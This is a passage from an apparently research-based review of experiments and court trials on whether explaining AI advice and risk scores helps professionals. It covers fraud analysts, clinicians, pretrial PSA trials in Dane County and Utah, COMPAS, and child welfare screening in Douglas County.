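This time the score made the analysts faster. It also made them more accurate, mainly because they blocked fewer genuine customers, although the revenue lost did not fall significantly. The explanations slowed them down again without improving their decisions, and explanations showing random factors did about as well as those showing real contributions.

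The explanations may even have made analysts worse at catching fraud, though the experiment was too small to confirm this. The share of frauds that analysts caught was about 10 percentage points lower with each of the three real explanations than with the score alone. With only about 75 frauds in each condition, that difference could easily arise by chance, but it would matter to a retailer if it were real.

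Analysts were sure of their decision 24% of the time with the score alone and 27–36% of the time with a real explanation. They rated the random and irrelevant explanations as poor, but their decisions were no worse with them. Amarasinghe and colleagues suggest that the analysts had learned to ignore explanations by the time they reached these placebos, which came last.

The artificial fraud rate may explain why the score did harm in the first experiment. Raising the share of frauds from 15% to 50% multiplies the odds of fraud by 5.7, so a payment with a 15% risk in normal work would have a 50% risk in that sample. A score that was accurate in normal work would therefore have understated the risk of almost every payment in the sample, and analysts who trusted it would have approved too many. The second experiment cannot confirm this explanation because it changed several other things too.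 An agency that tests a display on a sample with extra bad outcomes to save time could reach the wrong conclusion for the same reason.

In interviews afterwards, the analysts said the explanations drew their attention to parts of the payment record. They would have preferred an interface that displayed those parts more prominently and showed how the highlighted factors compared with past decisions.

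### The break-even error rate

Medical experiments show more clearly what happens when the advice is wrong. In *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm*, Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave 257 medical students 15 cases each. The students were in their fourth to sixth year and had finished their main hospital rotations. For each case, they divided 100 percentage points among five possible diagnoses, saw advice from ChatGPT-4o, and then revised their answer. They earned more the more points they put on the correct diagnosis. About half also saw the AI's written reasons, such as the symptoms that pointed to appendicitis.

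Accuracy here means the average probability that students gave to the correct diagnosis. When the advice was right, as it was in 73% of cases, the explanations raised accuracy by 6.3 percentage points. When the advice was wrong, they lowered it by 4.9 points. The abstract of an earlier draft, *AI Transparency Paradox*, gives these figures as 4.3 and 4.6, but a table in the same draft already shows the 6.3-point gain.

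These two effects determine how often the AI can be wrong before explanations do more harm than good. If e is the error rate, then:

average effect of explanations = (1 − e) × 6.3 − e × 4.9

The result is zero when e = 6.3 / (6.3 + 4.9), which is 56%.

| Error rate of the advice | Average effect of explanations on accuracy |
|---|---|
| 10% | +5.2 points |
| 27% (as in the experiment) | +3.3 points |
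| 40% | +1.8 points |
| 56% | 0 |
| 70% | −1.5 points |

If the gain and the loss were equal, the break-even rate would be 50%, so explanations that only make people follow all advice more closely would help whenever the advice was right more often than wrong. The figures in the draft's abstract are nearly equal and give a break-even rate of 48%.

The calculation values every point of accuracy equally. At an error rate of 27%, the benefit would disappear if a point lost to wrong advice mattered about 3.5 times as much as a point gained from right advice. That is plausible if a confident misdiagnosis leads to the wrong operation. The calculation also assumes that the two effects stay the same at every error rate, but students would probably trust the AI's reasons less if they knew it was wrong half the time.

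The break-even rate is harder to apply to a risk score. A court might reasonably give extra reminders to everyone with a 40% risk of missing a hearing, even though 60% of them would have come anyway. Counting those 60% as errors would put the error rate above the break-even point, yet the reminders could still be worthwhile. The decision depends on how bad each kind of mistake is, as it did for the fraud analysts.

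Khanna and colleagues also estimated how reliable the students seemed to think the AI was. A student who initially gives each diagnosis a 20% chance, and knows the advice is right 73% of the time, should raise the recommended diagnosis to 73%. A student who raises it to 88% is treating the AI as 88% accurate. In the draft, this implied accuracy averaged 84% for correct advice without an explanation and 88% with one. For wrong advice, it averaged 76% without an explanation and 79% with one. Students trusted the AI too much even without explanations, and the explanations increased that trust by a similar amount whether the advice was right or wrong.

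Explanations were no more helpful when the AI gave percentages for several diagnoses, a format closer to a risk score, than when it recommended a single diagnosis. With percentages, explanations raised accuracy by 6.0 points if the AI's advice was right and lowered it by 6.6 points if it was wrong, so they would reduce accuracy overall if the AI were wrong more than 48% of the time. With a single diagnosis, the gain was 6.6 points and the loss 3.1, which raises that threshold to 68%. The 3.1-point loss was not statistically significant, and the evidence that the formats differ is weak.

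### Skilled students and experienced doctors

Wrong explanations hurt the most capable students most. Khanna and colleagues ranked the students by the accuracy of their first diagnoses. In the top quarter, explanations raised accuracy by 4.2 points when the advice was right and lowered it by 10.0 when it was wrong. For this group, the gains and losses would cancel out if the AI were wrong 30% of the time, barely above its actual error rate of 27%. For the bottom quarter, the break-even rate is 67%. The draft reports that explanations lowered the top quarter's accuracy by 2 points overall, but its figures imply a gain of 0.4.

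Most of the harm came from the wrong advice itself rather than the reasons given for it. Students whose first diagnosis was right gave it an average probability of about 80% before they saw wrong advice, 36% after wrong advice without reasons, and 21% after wrong advice with reasons.

A second trial with medical students was less favourable to explanations. Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, found that misleading explanations made 111 novices less accurate, while correct ones did not significantly improve accuracy compared with no explanation. If correct explanations bring no gain, the break-even error rate is zero. A trial of this size could have missed a small gain, but because the two experiments differ, 56% should not serve as a general threshold.

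Results from students may not predict how experienced doctors respond. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, compared how primary care doctors and members of the public judged skin conditions. A language model's explanations made the public more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. Xu and colleagues report that experienced doctors benefited whether or not the AI was right. But both groups did worse when the AI's suggestion came first and was wrong.

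An earlier experiment found clinicians much more vulnerable. Axios' *AI guardrails can fall short in health care* (2023) reports that their diagnoses were 73% accurate without AI and 61.7% accurate with predictions from deliberately biased models. Adding explanations recovered only about 2 of the 11 percentage points lost. One of these models tended to diagnose heart failure in overweight people, and its explanation highlighted body fat. Like the participants who saw the price of each bathroom, the clinicians made little use of the information they were shown.

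### Overconfident troubleshooting

In the clinical experiments, people tended to follow wrong advice. DeStefano, Kellogg and colleagues (2022), in *Why Providing Humans with Interpretable Algorithms May, Counterintuitively, Lead to Lower Decision-making*, found the opposite problem at Tapestry, the fashion company that owns Coach and Kate Spade. Its staff decide how many of each product to send to each shop.

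Staff received recommendations from a weighted moving average of the last three weeks' sales for half of these decisions, and from a machine learning model they could not inspect for the other half. They overrode the weighted average more often. Brown reports in *Why employees are more likely to second-guess interpretable algorithms* that where the two models performed about equally well, these overrides led to more empty shelves and lower sales.

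DeStefano and colleagues explain this by what they call overconfident troubleshooting, in which people reject an interpretable algorithm's recommendation because they wrongly believe they understand the process behind it well enough to correct it. In 31 interviews with 14 employees, the researchers found that staff made up stories to connect the formula's inputs with its results, particularly when a recommendation surprised them.

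Suppose, for example, that the formula gives weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to the last three weeks' sales, starting with the most recent, and a shop sold 12, 10 and 40 bags in those weeks. The formula recommends 6 + 3 + 8 = 17 bags. An employee who decides that the 40 was a fluke, and averages the other two weeks in the same proportions, sends 11. Seeing the weights makes this correction equally easy whether the employee knows that a promotion caused the 40 or is only guessing. If the employee knows about a promotion, the correction is a good use of private information, because the formula takes no account of promotions. If the employee is guessing, the shop may run out of bags.

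In the apartment experiments, visible weights had the opposite effect in unusual cases, and participants corrected the formula too little. Tapestry's staff had firm ideas about why products sell, which may have made them quicker to find fault with a formula they could follow. But the comparison between Tapestry's models does not isolate the effect of visibility. The machine learning model used 16 weeks of data and accounted for promotions and holidays, so staff had fewer good reasons to correct it. They also knew that respected coworkers had helped develop and test it, which DeStefano and colleagues call social proofing. A stricter test would give two groups the same formula and hide the weights from one.

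### Explanations that staff can check

Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration*, report the most favourable results with professionals. They asked factory workers at Siemens to inspect 200 images of electronic products for defects such as missing components. All the workers saw a reference image of a faultless product and a quality score from 0 to 100. One randomly chosen group also saw an explanation in the form of a heatmap, which coloured the places where the AI suspected a defect.

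In a second experiment, 113 American radiologists looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays, again with either a score alone or the same score and a heatmap. The main measure was balanced accuracy, which averages the share of faulty items that people detected and the share of sound items they passed.

| | Workers, score only | Workers, heatmap | Radiologists, score only | Radiologists, heatmap |
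|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 79.1% | 83.8% |
| Faults or lesions detected | 82.0% | 93.0% | 90.4% | 90.4% |
| Correct predictions followed | 93.5% | 98.6% | 72.4% | 82.1% |
| Wrong predictions overruled | 86.4% | 96.9% | 57.7% | 50.8% |

The heatmap helped the factory workers follow more correct predictions and overrule more wrong ones, without taking longer. Nearly three-quarters of the workers with heatmaps did better than the AI alone.

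With the heatmap, the radiologists improved only because they rejected fewer correct predictions. They also overruled fewer wrong ones. The researchers do not report whether that drop was statistically significant, but there is no sign that the heatmap helped radiologists catch errors. The radiologists' results resemble those of the medical students, who improved overall because they followed mostly good advice more closely.

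This difference supports the idea that explanations help people catch errors when they can check the explanation against the object itself. A worker who sees a coloured patch can compare that spot with the reference image to see whether a component is missing, while a radiologist who sees one on an X-ray still has to judge whether the shadow is a lesion. The two groups also differed in training, task and the quality of their AI, so the comparison is only suggestive.

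A risk score is more like the X-ray than the circuit board because it predicts something that has not happened yet. The operator can check the score's inputs against the file, much as the worker checks one component, but cannot check whether a missed date should have a weight of 1.2.

### Experts' confidence in their own ability

Seeing how a model works may also change how experts judge themselves. *Knowing (Not) to Know* reports two experiments with 149 German estate agents, who predicted apartments' listing prices, and 200 finance and insurance professionals, who predicted whether borrowers would repay loans. In half of the conditions, participants first saw graphs of how each factor affected the AI's predictions on average. Participants then decided, for each case, whether to make the prediction themselves or leave it to the AI, without seeing the AI's answer.

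Estate agents who had not seen the graphs expected to get 54% of prices within 10% of the true figure but managed only 11%. Those who had seen the graphs expected 44% and managed 14%. The gap between expected and actual performance shrank from 43 to 29 percentage points, and lower confidence accounted for about three-quarters of the change. Seeing the graphs did not significantly improve the agents' predictions or their opinion of the AI.

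The retail staff became overconfident when they could inspect a formula, but the estate agents became more modest. One possible reason is that the agents studied the model before they had a case to decide and had to answer a question testing their understanding, whereas the retail staff examined the formula just after it produced a number that surprised them. Another is that people more readily correct a simple average than a complex model shown in eight graphs. No experiment has compared these explanations.

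The graphs resemble a display of weights because they describe the whole model and stay the same for every case. The results are therefore some of the best evidence for teaching professionals the weights in advance, as the baseball experiments did with students. But the agents could choose whether to make each prediction themselves or use the model's, and an operator who must decide every case cannot use the score in place of their own judgement. The benefit may carry over if the same modesty about their own judgement helps the operator decide when to ask a colleague or gather more information.

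### Persuasive reasons for rejection

Explanations can affect acceptances and rejections differently when an organisation screens many proposals. *The Narrative AI Advantage* (Lane, 2025) describes a field experiment in which 72 experts and 156 community screeners assessed 48 proposals for a global health competition. GPT-4 recommended passing or failing each proposal. One group of screeners saw only the recommendation, another also saw a written rationale, and a third worked without AI. The Harvard Business School AI Institute describes the community screeners as non-experts, so the experiment is weaker evidence about professionals than its setting suggests.

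Lane, Boussioux and colleagues report in *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* that adding rationales to the AI's recommendations made screeners follow the AI more often but did not improve their decisions. In that version of the study, both groups with AI still did better than the group without it. Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, reports that in the 2026 version, recommendations alone improved decisions, but recommendations with rationales did not.

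The harm in the 2026 version came mainly from rejections. Screeners who saw rationales were especially likely to accept a recommendation to fail a proposal, even when an independent expert panel thought it should advance. Wright quotes the researchers' conclusion that rationales suppress "productive overrides", in which a person correctly rejects bad advice. An average across all decisions can hide this pattern. It can also be hard to detect because later reviewers may notice a weak proposal that passed but will probably never see a good one that failed.

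These rationales were fluent text written by a language model, and they did not necessarily describe how the model reached its recommendation. The weights of an additive score do show how it is calculated, and they may also be less persuasive because they are presented as a list of numbers rather than an argument.

### Whether a different score changes an expert's decision

All of this matters only if experts pay attention to the score. In *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026) tested whether they do, using 19,545 applications to a selective American university in the 2021–22 admissions cycle. Admissions officers saw a score from 1 to 10 beside each application, showing the applicant's predicted chance of admission relative to other applicants.

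Lee and colleagues built two models that used the same factors and had similar accuracy, but trained them on slightly different past data. The models gave different scores to more than 70% of applicants. For each application, the officer saw the score from one model, chosen at random. This let the researchers measure the effect of a higher score without deliberately giving anyone a score from a worse model.

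On average, a higher score did not meaningfully raise an applicant's chance of admission, even when the two models disagreed substantially. Officers also read essays and recommendation letters, which the models did not use, and the university never admitted or rejected anyone on the score alone. The models were trained on past admissions, so the score may have added little to what officers would conclude from their own reading.

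The result eases concern about arbitrary differences between models, but it does not show that the officers used the score well. People who ignore a score avoid its errors but miss the benefit of its accuracy. Admissions decisions also have no single right answer against which to measure overreliance or underreliance. When a score has so little influence, displaying its weights could change decisions only by making officers take it more seriously or by changing how they read the rest of the file.

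### Risk scores and recommendations

Few of these experiments tested a risk score:

| Experiment | Participants | What the system produced | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jesus and colleagues; Amarasinghe and colleagues | Fraud analysts | Risk score | Six largest contributions |
| Khanna and colleagues | Medical students | Recommended diagnosis or probabilities for several | Written reasons |
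| Xu and colleagues | Doctors and the public | Suggested diagnosis | Written reasons |
| DeStefano and colleagues | Retail staff | Recommended quantity | Formula that staff could inspect |
| Senoner and colleagues | Factory workers and radiologists | Score for a fault or lesion already present | Heatmap |
| *Knowing (Not) to Know* | Estate agents and finance professionals | Predicted price or loan repayment, hidden until the end | Graphs of each factor's average effect |
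| Lane and colleagues | Mostly non-expert screeners | Pass-or-fail recommendation | Written reasons |
| Lee and colleagues | Admissions officers | Score for the chance of admission | None |

None of these experiments gave professionals a risk score and varied only whether they could see its weights. Only the two fraud experiments gave professionals the same risk score with and without an explanation, but the explanations showed contributions instead of weights, and both experiments relied on the same three analysts. The retail formula had fixed weights, but it recommended quantities of stock instead of scoring risk.

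## Court trials of a score with public weights

American judges have taken part in randomised trials of the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a risk score whose weights are public. The PSA estimates how likely a newly arrested person is to miss court or be arrested again before the case ends. The trials took place in working courts with real defendants, so they are much closer to an operator's daily work than most of the experiments with professionals.

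### What the judge receives

The PSA uses nine factors: the person's age and eight facts about the current charge and criminal record. It leaves out race and gender. It separately scores the risks of missing court and of a new arrest from 1 to 6, and gives a yes-or-no flag for the risk of arrest for a violent offence. A table in Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *Public Safety Assessment* (2020) shows which factors count towards each of these three results. A pending charge counts towards all three.

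The weights are whole numbers. The foundation that funded the tool released them in a fact sheet, the Laura and John Arnold Foundation's *Public Safety Assessment* (2016). The published points for missing court are:

| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Pending charge at the time of arrest | 1 |
| Any earlier conviction | 1 |
| Missed court date in the past two years | 2 for one, 4 for two or more |
| Missed court date more than two years ago | 1 |

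Zero points becomes a score of 1, and the maximum of 7 points becomes a score of 6. A 30-year-old with a pending charge, one recent missed court date and no convictions has 3 points and a score of 4. Without the missed court date, he would have 1 point and a score of 2. Each jurisdiction then uses its own rules, called a Decision Making Framework, to turn the three results into a recommendation, such as release without cash bail.

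According to *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026), the judge's report contains the three results, the person's nine inputs, the events in the criminal record behind those inputs, and the recommendation. The list does not include the weights. Utah Courts' *PSA FAQs* refer questions about the formula to the foundation's document. The weights therefore seem to appear only in published guidance. A judge would see the score of 4 and the recent missed date, but would have to look up the formula to learn that the missed date supplied two of the three points behind that score.

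### The trial in Dane County

In Dane County, Wisconsin, a court commissioner decides soon after an arrest whether the person must deposit cash to leave jail or can sign a promise to return to court, known as a signature bond. From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, staff calculated the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) for every eligible case but gave the commissioner the printed report only if the case number was even. Researchers can therefore compare the commissioner's decisions with the PSA's recommendation even in cases where the commissioner never saw it.

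Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed 1,891 cases from the first year. Decisions matched the recommendation in 69.9% of cases without the PSA report and 75.5% with it, so most of the agreement was not caused by seeing the report. The trial's table gives the 70% figure for cases without the report, but Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite it as the rate at which judges who received the report followed it. Both groups had 705 signature bonds, so the report changed who received one without changing the total.

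It is harder to tell whether these changes made decisions more accurate. A commissioner can err by requiring cash from someone who would have come to court anyway, or by accepting a signature from someone who then stays away. Researchers can count only the second mistake, because they never see whether a person who had to deposit cash would have come to court on a signature bond.

Ben-Michael and colleagues show that they can nevertheless compare the two groups. Let p be the share of people who would appear in court if they only had to sign. Then:

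error rate = (p − share who signed and appeared) + share who signed and missed court

Let p be the share of defendants who would appear in court if released on a signature. Because the assignment was effectively random, p should be the same in both groups, so it cancels when we subtract one error rate from the other. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) shows that without the report, 51.6% signed and appeared and 23.1% signed and missed court, so the error rate is p − 28.5%. With the report, it is p − 27.7%. The error rate is therefore 0.8 percentage points higher with the report, but the standard error of this difference is nearly 4 points. The trial found no improvement, though it could have missed an improvement of several points.

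For missed court dates and violent arrests, Ben-Michael and colleagues found that following every recommendation would have led to significantly more errors than the commissioner made, with or without the report. The recommendations tended to require cash bail from too many people who would have caused no trouble.

The final results covered all 30 months and were similar. Griffin, Danser and colleagues (2024), in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*, found that decisions moved modestly towards the recommendations. Among people with a score of 5 for new arrest, for example, 45% received a signature bond when the commissioner had the report, compared with 58% when he did not. Rearrests did not change significantly (28% with the report, 27% without), and neither did missed court dates, days in jail or measures of racial fairness.

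Griffin and colleagues offer two tentative explanations. The PSA may have separated risks poorly in Dane County, where people with high scores missed court only modestly more often than people with low ones. Bail may also have had little influence on behaviour, since they estimate that only about 5% of arrested people would misbehave on a signature bond but not on low cash bail. If that is right, even a perfectly informed commissioner could not have prevented many missed court dates or new crimes. A better display could still have spared some people unnecessary bail.

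### The trial in Utah

In the second trial, judges in four Utah counties decided without a hearing. They read the charges and the arresting officer's sworn account online, and could search criminal records themselves. For randomly chosen defendants, the file also contained the PSA report.

Imai, Shin and colleagues give the results as shares of all cases in each group. Judges followed a recommendation to release without bail in 13.3% of all cases without the report and 18.0% with it. They required cash bail despite such a recommendation in 52.7% and 46.1% of all cases. How often judges released when the recommendation was to release is therefore:

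without the report: 13.3 / (13.3 + 52.7) = 20%

with the report: 18.0 / (18.0 + 46.1) = 28%

The figures of 52.7% and 46.1% appear to be shares of all cases, although the paper's wording could suggest that they are shares of only those cases with a recommendation to release. If they are shares of all cases, the recommendation was to release in 66.0% of one group and 64.1% of the other, which is about as similar as randomly assigned groups should be. On the other reading, the recommendation was to release in 28% and 33% of cases, a gap too wide to be chance in groups of about 5,000. The cell counts also imply a total of about 9,860 cases, so the paper's figure of 9,855 probably counts the first arrests that the researchers analysed, not a larger set from which they selected them.

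The same calculation works for Dane County, where "release" in the table below means a signature bond:

| | Dane County, no report | Dane County, report | Utah, no report | Utah, report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation was to release | 64% | 65% | 66% | 64% |
| Judge released | 75% | 74% | 18% | 24% |
| Decision matched the recommendation | 70% | 76% | 42% | 48% |
| Judge released when that was recommended | 85% | 89% | 20% | 28% |
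| Judge released when it was not | 57% | 48% | 15% | 16% |

The recommendations favored release about equally often in both court systems, but Dane County's commissioner released three-quarters of people, while Utah's judges released fewer than a quarter. The commissioner was more lenient than the recommendations, and Utah's judges were much harsher. Seeing the report raised agreement with the recommendations by about 6 percentage points in both places. Local practice therefore affected a person's chance of release far more than whether the judge saw the report.

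Utah's result is somewhat more encouraging, because judges with the report released more people without a detectable rise in rearrests. Weighting the paper's rearrest rates by the shares above gives an overall rate of 16.3% without the report and 17.1% with it, a difference small enough to be chance. Imai, Shin and colleagues caution that raw rearrest rates cannot show how often judges decided correctly, because nobody knows how the people given cash bail would have behaved without it.

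### How judges used the report

For *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF System* (2020), Greiner, Halen and colleagues observed hearings in Dane County and interviewed the people involved. Hearings typically lasted three to seven minutes. The commissioner usually mentioned the PSA-DMF report aloud and often asked the lawyers why they disagreed with it, though the lawyers had received it only minutes earlier.

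Jason Hanson, the commissioner who heard the great majority of the cases, read the inputs as well as the scores. He began with the score for missing court and the missed dates behind it, especially those from the past two years. He then checked for a pending case, which the prosecutor did not always know about. He paid less attention to the recommendation because he doubted that it was based on evidence.

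Nicholas McNamara, a judge who later reviewed bail decisions, also read the two scores and the events behind them. He gave the violence flag little attention because he did not know how the tool calculated it. The foundation had published that calculation, so publishing weights evidently does not ensure that judges know them. McNamara's reaction also suggests that a judge may discount a result he cannot explain. In the apartment experiments, by contrast, people followed a formula about as closely whether or not they saw its weights. One interview is weak evidence, and nobody tested whether knowing the calculation would have changed McNamara's decisions.

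Hanson believed the PSA improved his decisions. When Greiner asked how he would react if the trial found no effect, he answered, "I'd be astonished." His confidence is understandable. About 70% of his decisions would probably have matched the recommendations anyway, and he could not see what would have happened in the same cases without the report.

The one clear change in the interim analysis was that bail types and amounts varied less among cases with the report than among those without it. The report made decisions more consistent but not necessarily better, because the commissioner may have stopped responding to relevant facts that the score omits.

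### Why the trials cannot isolate the weights

These trials compare a full report with no report, so any effect could come from the scores, the recommendation, the inputs or the criminal record behind them. In Utah, judges without the report had to search the records themselves, so a list of past events could have changed decisions even without a score.

The weights were public throughout the trials, so judges could already know them or look them up in every case, regardless of group. The trials therefore provide no estimate of the effect of displaying the weights in the report.

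Judges may also carry what they learn from one group of cases to the other. Hanson told the researchers that, as he became familiar with the PSA, he could increasingly guess its scores in cases where he did not receive them. Participants in the pilot for the third apartment experiment similarly began to apply the formula's weights before seeing its prediction. If Hanson's guesses were good, cases without the report also benefited from it, and the trial understates its effect. Utah's trial assigned defendants to groups instead of single cases, but the same judges decided cases in both groups.

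Raji and Liu (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, argue that a judge who sees a score in only half of the cases may instead partly ignore it, because people like to decide consistently. The same judge might rely on it more if it came with every case. Raji and Liu suggest varying the share of cases in which each judge sees the score, to test whether the judge's response depends on how often it appears.

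A trial of the weights would need at least two groups of judges who received the same report, one with the weights printed on it and one without. Assigning judges rather than cases to the groups would stop knowledge of the weights from passing from one group to the other. The trial would have to be large. In Dane County, the entire report raised agreement by 5.6 points, with a standard error of 2.0. If printing the weights changed agreement by 1 point, a trial would need about 60,000 equally variable cases to have an 80% chance of detecting the change, and more if it assigned judges rather than cases.

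### When judges have other aims

A judge who estimates the risk perfectly may still depart from the recommendation. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi point out that sentencing judges also consider deterrence and just punishment. At a bail hearing, a judge may worry about blame. If a released defendant commits a violent crime, newspapers may name the judge, but nobody can identify a jailed defendant who would have behaved well.

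Suppose that a judge assigns a loss of B to a missed court date and a loss of C to needless bail, and requires bail whenever releasing someone without it has the higher expected loss. The judge then requires bail when the risk of a missed date is above C / (B + C). If the two losses are equal, the threshold is 50%. A judge who fears blame, and treats a missed date as nine times as bad as needless bail, has a threshold of 10%.

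With the invented score, an operator who knew the weights could work out that a clerk's mistake had raised a defendant's risk from 23% to 50%. Correcting the mistake could change the decision of a judge with a threshold of 40%, but a judge with a threshold of 10% would require bail of everyone, since the lowest risk the score can give is 12%. Knowing the weights could improve the second judge's understanding without changing any decisions. Utah's low release rate is consistent with such a low threshold, but it could equally reflect local rules or facts in the officers' accounts that the PSA does not use.

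A score can also help a judge share the blame for a decision. Urban Milwaukee's *Algorithms Can Decide Pre-Trial Jail* describes a Dane County hearing for a man with three pending cases and a missed court date. The prosecution wanted $300 in cash. The court official, Asmus, called it "a close call" and ordered a signature bond to "go along with the Public Safety Assessment". Printing the weights would probably have made little difference, whether he found the score informative or welcomed a way to share the blame.

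Sentencing in Virginia shows how judges' other aims lead them to depart from a score. The state introduced a risk score in 2003 to identify low-risk offenders who could avoid prison. Stevenson and Doleac (2024), as summarised by Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, found that judges often departed from its recommendations and that its influence declined over time. In their simulation, if judges had always followed the score, sentences would have been shorter and fewer people would have gone to prison, but reoffending would have been slightly higher. The simulation assumes that people in prison would have reoffended at the same rate as released people with the same score.

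Age, marital status and employment predicted more lenient sentences than the score recommended, while Black defendants received longer ones. Stevenson and Doleac found that judges were systematically lenient with young defendants despite their high risk of reoffending. Youth raises a risk score, but many judges regard it as a reason to punish less. If the screen showed the weight for youth, such a judge could deliberately subtract it. The risk estimate would then be less accurate, but the sentence might be closer to what the judge considers just. The harsher treatment of Black defendants has no such justification, and seeing the weights might not correct it, because the judge's own bias is not part of the score's formula.

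In a study of 62 bail judges by Angelova and two co-authors, a minority made better decisions than the algorithm when they overrode it. These judges were less likely to release people whose cases had aggravating circumstances. The judges who did worse than the algorithm were more likely to jail people with an address in another state, although an out-of-state address predicted misconduct poorly. Both groups used information that the algorithm lacked, but only the first group's information was useful. Displaying the weights can show judges that a score omits the address, but not whether the address should count.

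Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that risk scores have so far had at most a modest effect on judges' decisions, and they see no sign of widespread overreliance. They cite a meta-analysis of 22 observational studies that found small reductions in imprisonment and reoffending, but more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias. If judges already override scores often, a display that encourages them to find fault with the formula could do more harm than one that encourages them to trust it. Whether it does depends on the quality of the score, and in Dane County more trust might have made decisions worse.

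### A secret formula and a written warning

The company behind COMPAS, a commercial tool that many American courts use, treats the tool's weights as a trade secret, but outsiders can still check its overall results. For *Machine Bias*, Angwin, Larson and colleagues (2016) obtained the scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, and followed them for two years. Of the people COMPAS marked as likely to reoffend, 61% were arrested again. It wrongly marked Black defendants as future criminals at almost twice the rate of white defendants. The company, then called Northpointe, disputed the analysis.

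Such an audit does not help a defendant who wants to know why his score is high. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Eric Loomis challenged his prison sentence before the Wisconsin Supreme Court because the sentencing judge had referred to his COMPAS scores. He argued that he could not test the scores' accuracy without knowing how the tool weighed its factors. The court rejected the challenge, reasoning that he could check the inputs, which came from his answers and public records, and that the judge had other grounds for the sentence. But it ruled that a score must not decide whether someone goes to prison or for how long.

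The court also required a written warning in any pre-sentence report that contains COMPAS scores. The warning must state that the company has refused to disclose how the tool weighs its factors, that the scores describe groups and not individuals, that nobody has validated the tool for Wisconsin's population, and that some studies have raised the question of bias against minorities. Judges therefore have reasons to doubt the scores in general, but the warning doesn't help them check whether a particular score is wrong.

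Engel and Grgić-Hlača tested the warning in *Machine Advice with a Warning about Machine Limitations* (2021). They asked lay people with jury experience to decide on bail in fifty past cases with known outcomes. The warnings changed participants' confidence and their estimates of the risk of reoffending, but not their decisions to grant bail. Participants also did not become better at identifying who went on to reoffend. Simplifying the wording or telling participants how inaccurate the predictions were did not help. Professional judges might respond differently, but the result fits the threshold account, in which people can change their estimate of a risk and still make the same decision.

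## How child welfare workers use scores

The court trials recorded what judges decided but, apart from a few interviews, not how they reasoned. Researchers have observed more of the reasoning in child welfare agencies, where staff often decide in teams and discuss each case aloud. When someone, such as a teacher or relative, reports suspected abuse or neglect, staff either send the report for investigation (screen it in) or close it without one (screen it out), usually within minutes. American agencies received 4.3 million reports in 2018 and investigated 56% of them. Only 16.8% of the investigated reports turned out to involve abuse or neglect, according to *Sibyl* (Zytek, Liu and colleagues, 2021).

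### What workers in Douglas County saw

In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) analysed verbatim transcripts of 41 meetings in Douglas County, Colorado, in which child welfare teams discussed 207 reports. The county was running a randomised trial, so only some teams could see a risk score, which estimated the chance that the child would be placed in foster care or elsewhere outside the home within two years.

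The score came from a lasso regression, a method that estimates an additive formula and sets the weights of less useful factors to zero. It drew on 460 possible factors from child welfare and public benefit records. Workers saw a dial with a score from 1 to 20 and a chart of the predicted placement rate at each score. The screen did not show the factors, inputs, contributions or weights.

At a compulsory three-hour training session, workers heard which kinds of records the score used, and that it did not use the current report. The session did not cover the technical details. Some workers admitted they had not read the training materials, and some did not know which records the score was based on.

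The formula was additive, so the county could have shown exact weights, but a list of up to 460 would have been little use to teams that spent about 12 minutes on each report. The county told teams to discuss the report and form a first view before opening the score. In the apartment-price experiments, the harm from visible weights disappeared when participants made their own estimate first.

### Scores in the middle and at the extremes

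When a very high or very low score agreed with the team's view, workers noted the agreement and moved on. Eiermann and colleagues found no case of anyone questioning a score that supported the team's decision. An error in such a score would probably have gone unnoticed, although it might not have changed the decision.

Workers found scores near the middle frustrating because they had to choose between two actions and the scores didn't clearly favor either. One said of a score of 12, "That's a very neutral number for me." Another called such scores useless.

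These workers may have misread the scale. The score is a rank, so a middle score does not mean a 50% risk. Children who scored below 9 had less than a 5% chance of placement, and even those who scored 20 had only a 35% chance. One team that was unsure about a report saw a score of 8 and took it to be inconclusive, when it meant that placement was unlikely. The chart beside the dial showed this, but workers discussed only the score. The low placement risk would not have settled whether to investigate, but it was more informative than the team realised.

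The researchers found two cases in which a score changed the decision, both towards more intervention. In one, a team had decided to close a report of physical abuse but reconsidered the child's unexplained cuts after seeing a score of 16. In the other, a score of 20 led workers to alert the colleagues already handling an earlier report about the same child.

Eiermann and colleagues also tested whether reports with higher scores were investigated more often and found no significant association. They take this to confirm that scores rarely changed workers' minds. This is weak evidence, because the margin of error is wide enough that a score of 20 could have tripled the odds of an investigation compared with a score of 1. The county's randomised trial is better suited to the question and, according to their summary, found that workers who had the scores were slightly more likely to investigate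 high-scoring reports and no less likely to close low-scoring ones.

### How workers explained disagreement

Teams often guessed the score before looking. In one exchange, a worker guessed 8, learned that the score was 15, asked whether the family had a history with the agency, and decided to "stick with 8". When a score surprised them, workers usually looked for faults in the tool instead of reconsidering the report. They said that it gave too much weight to the past or to particular factors, or that it lacked context.

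Without a list of factors, they had to guess what the score had counted. Some of their guesses were right:

| What workers believed | What the formula did |
|---|---|
| It did not use the current report | Correct |
| A long history with the agency raised the score | It did use past referrals |
| A parent's criminal record raised the score | It did not use parents' criminal records |
| Alcohol abuse, alleged sexual abuse and a young child had especially large effects | Workers had no weights with which to check |

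The first belief gave workers a good reason to depart from some scores. If a child had been injured in the incident that prompted the report, the team knew about an injury that the score did not include, and was right to take it into account.

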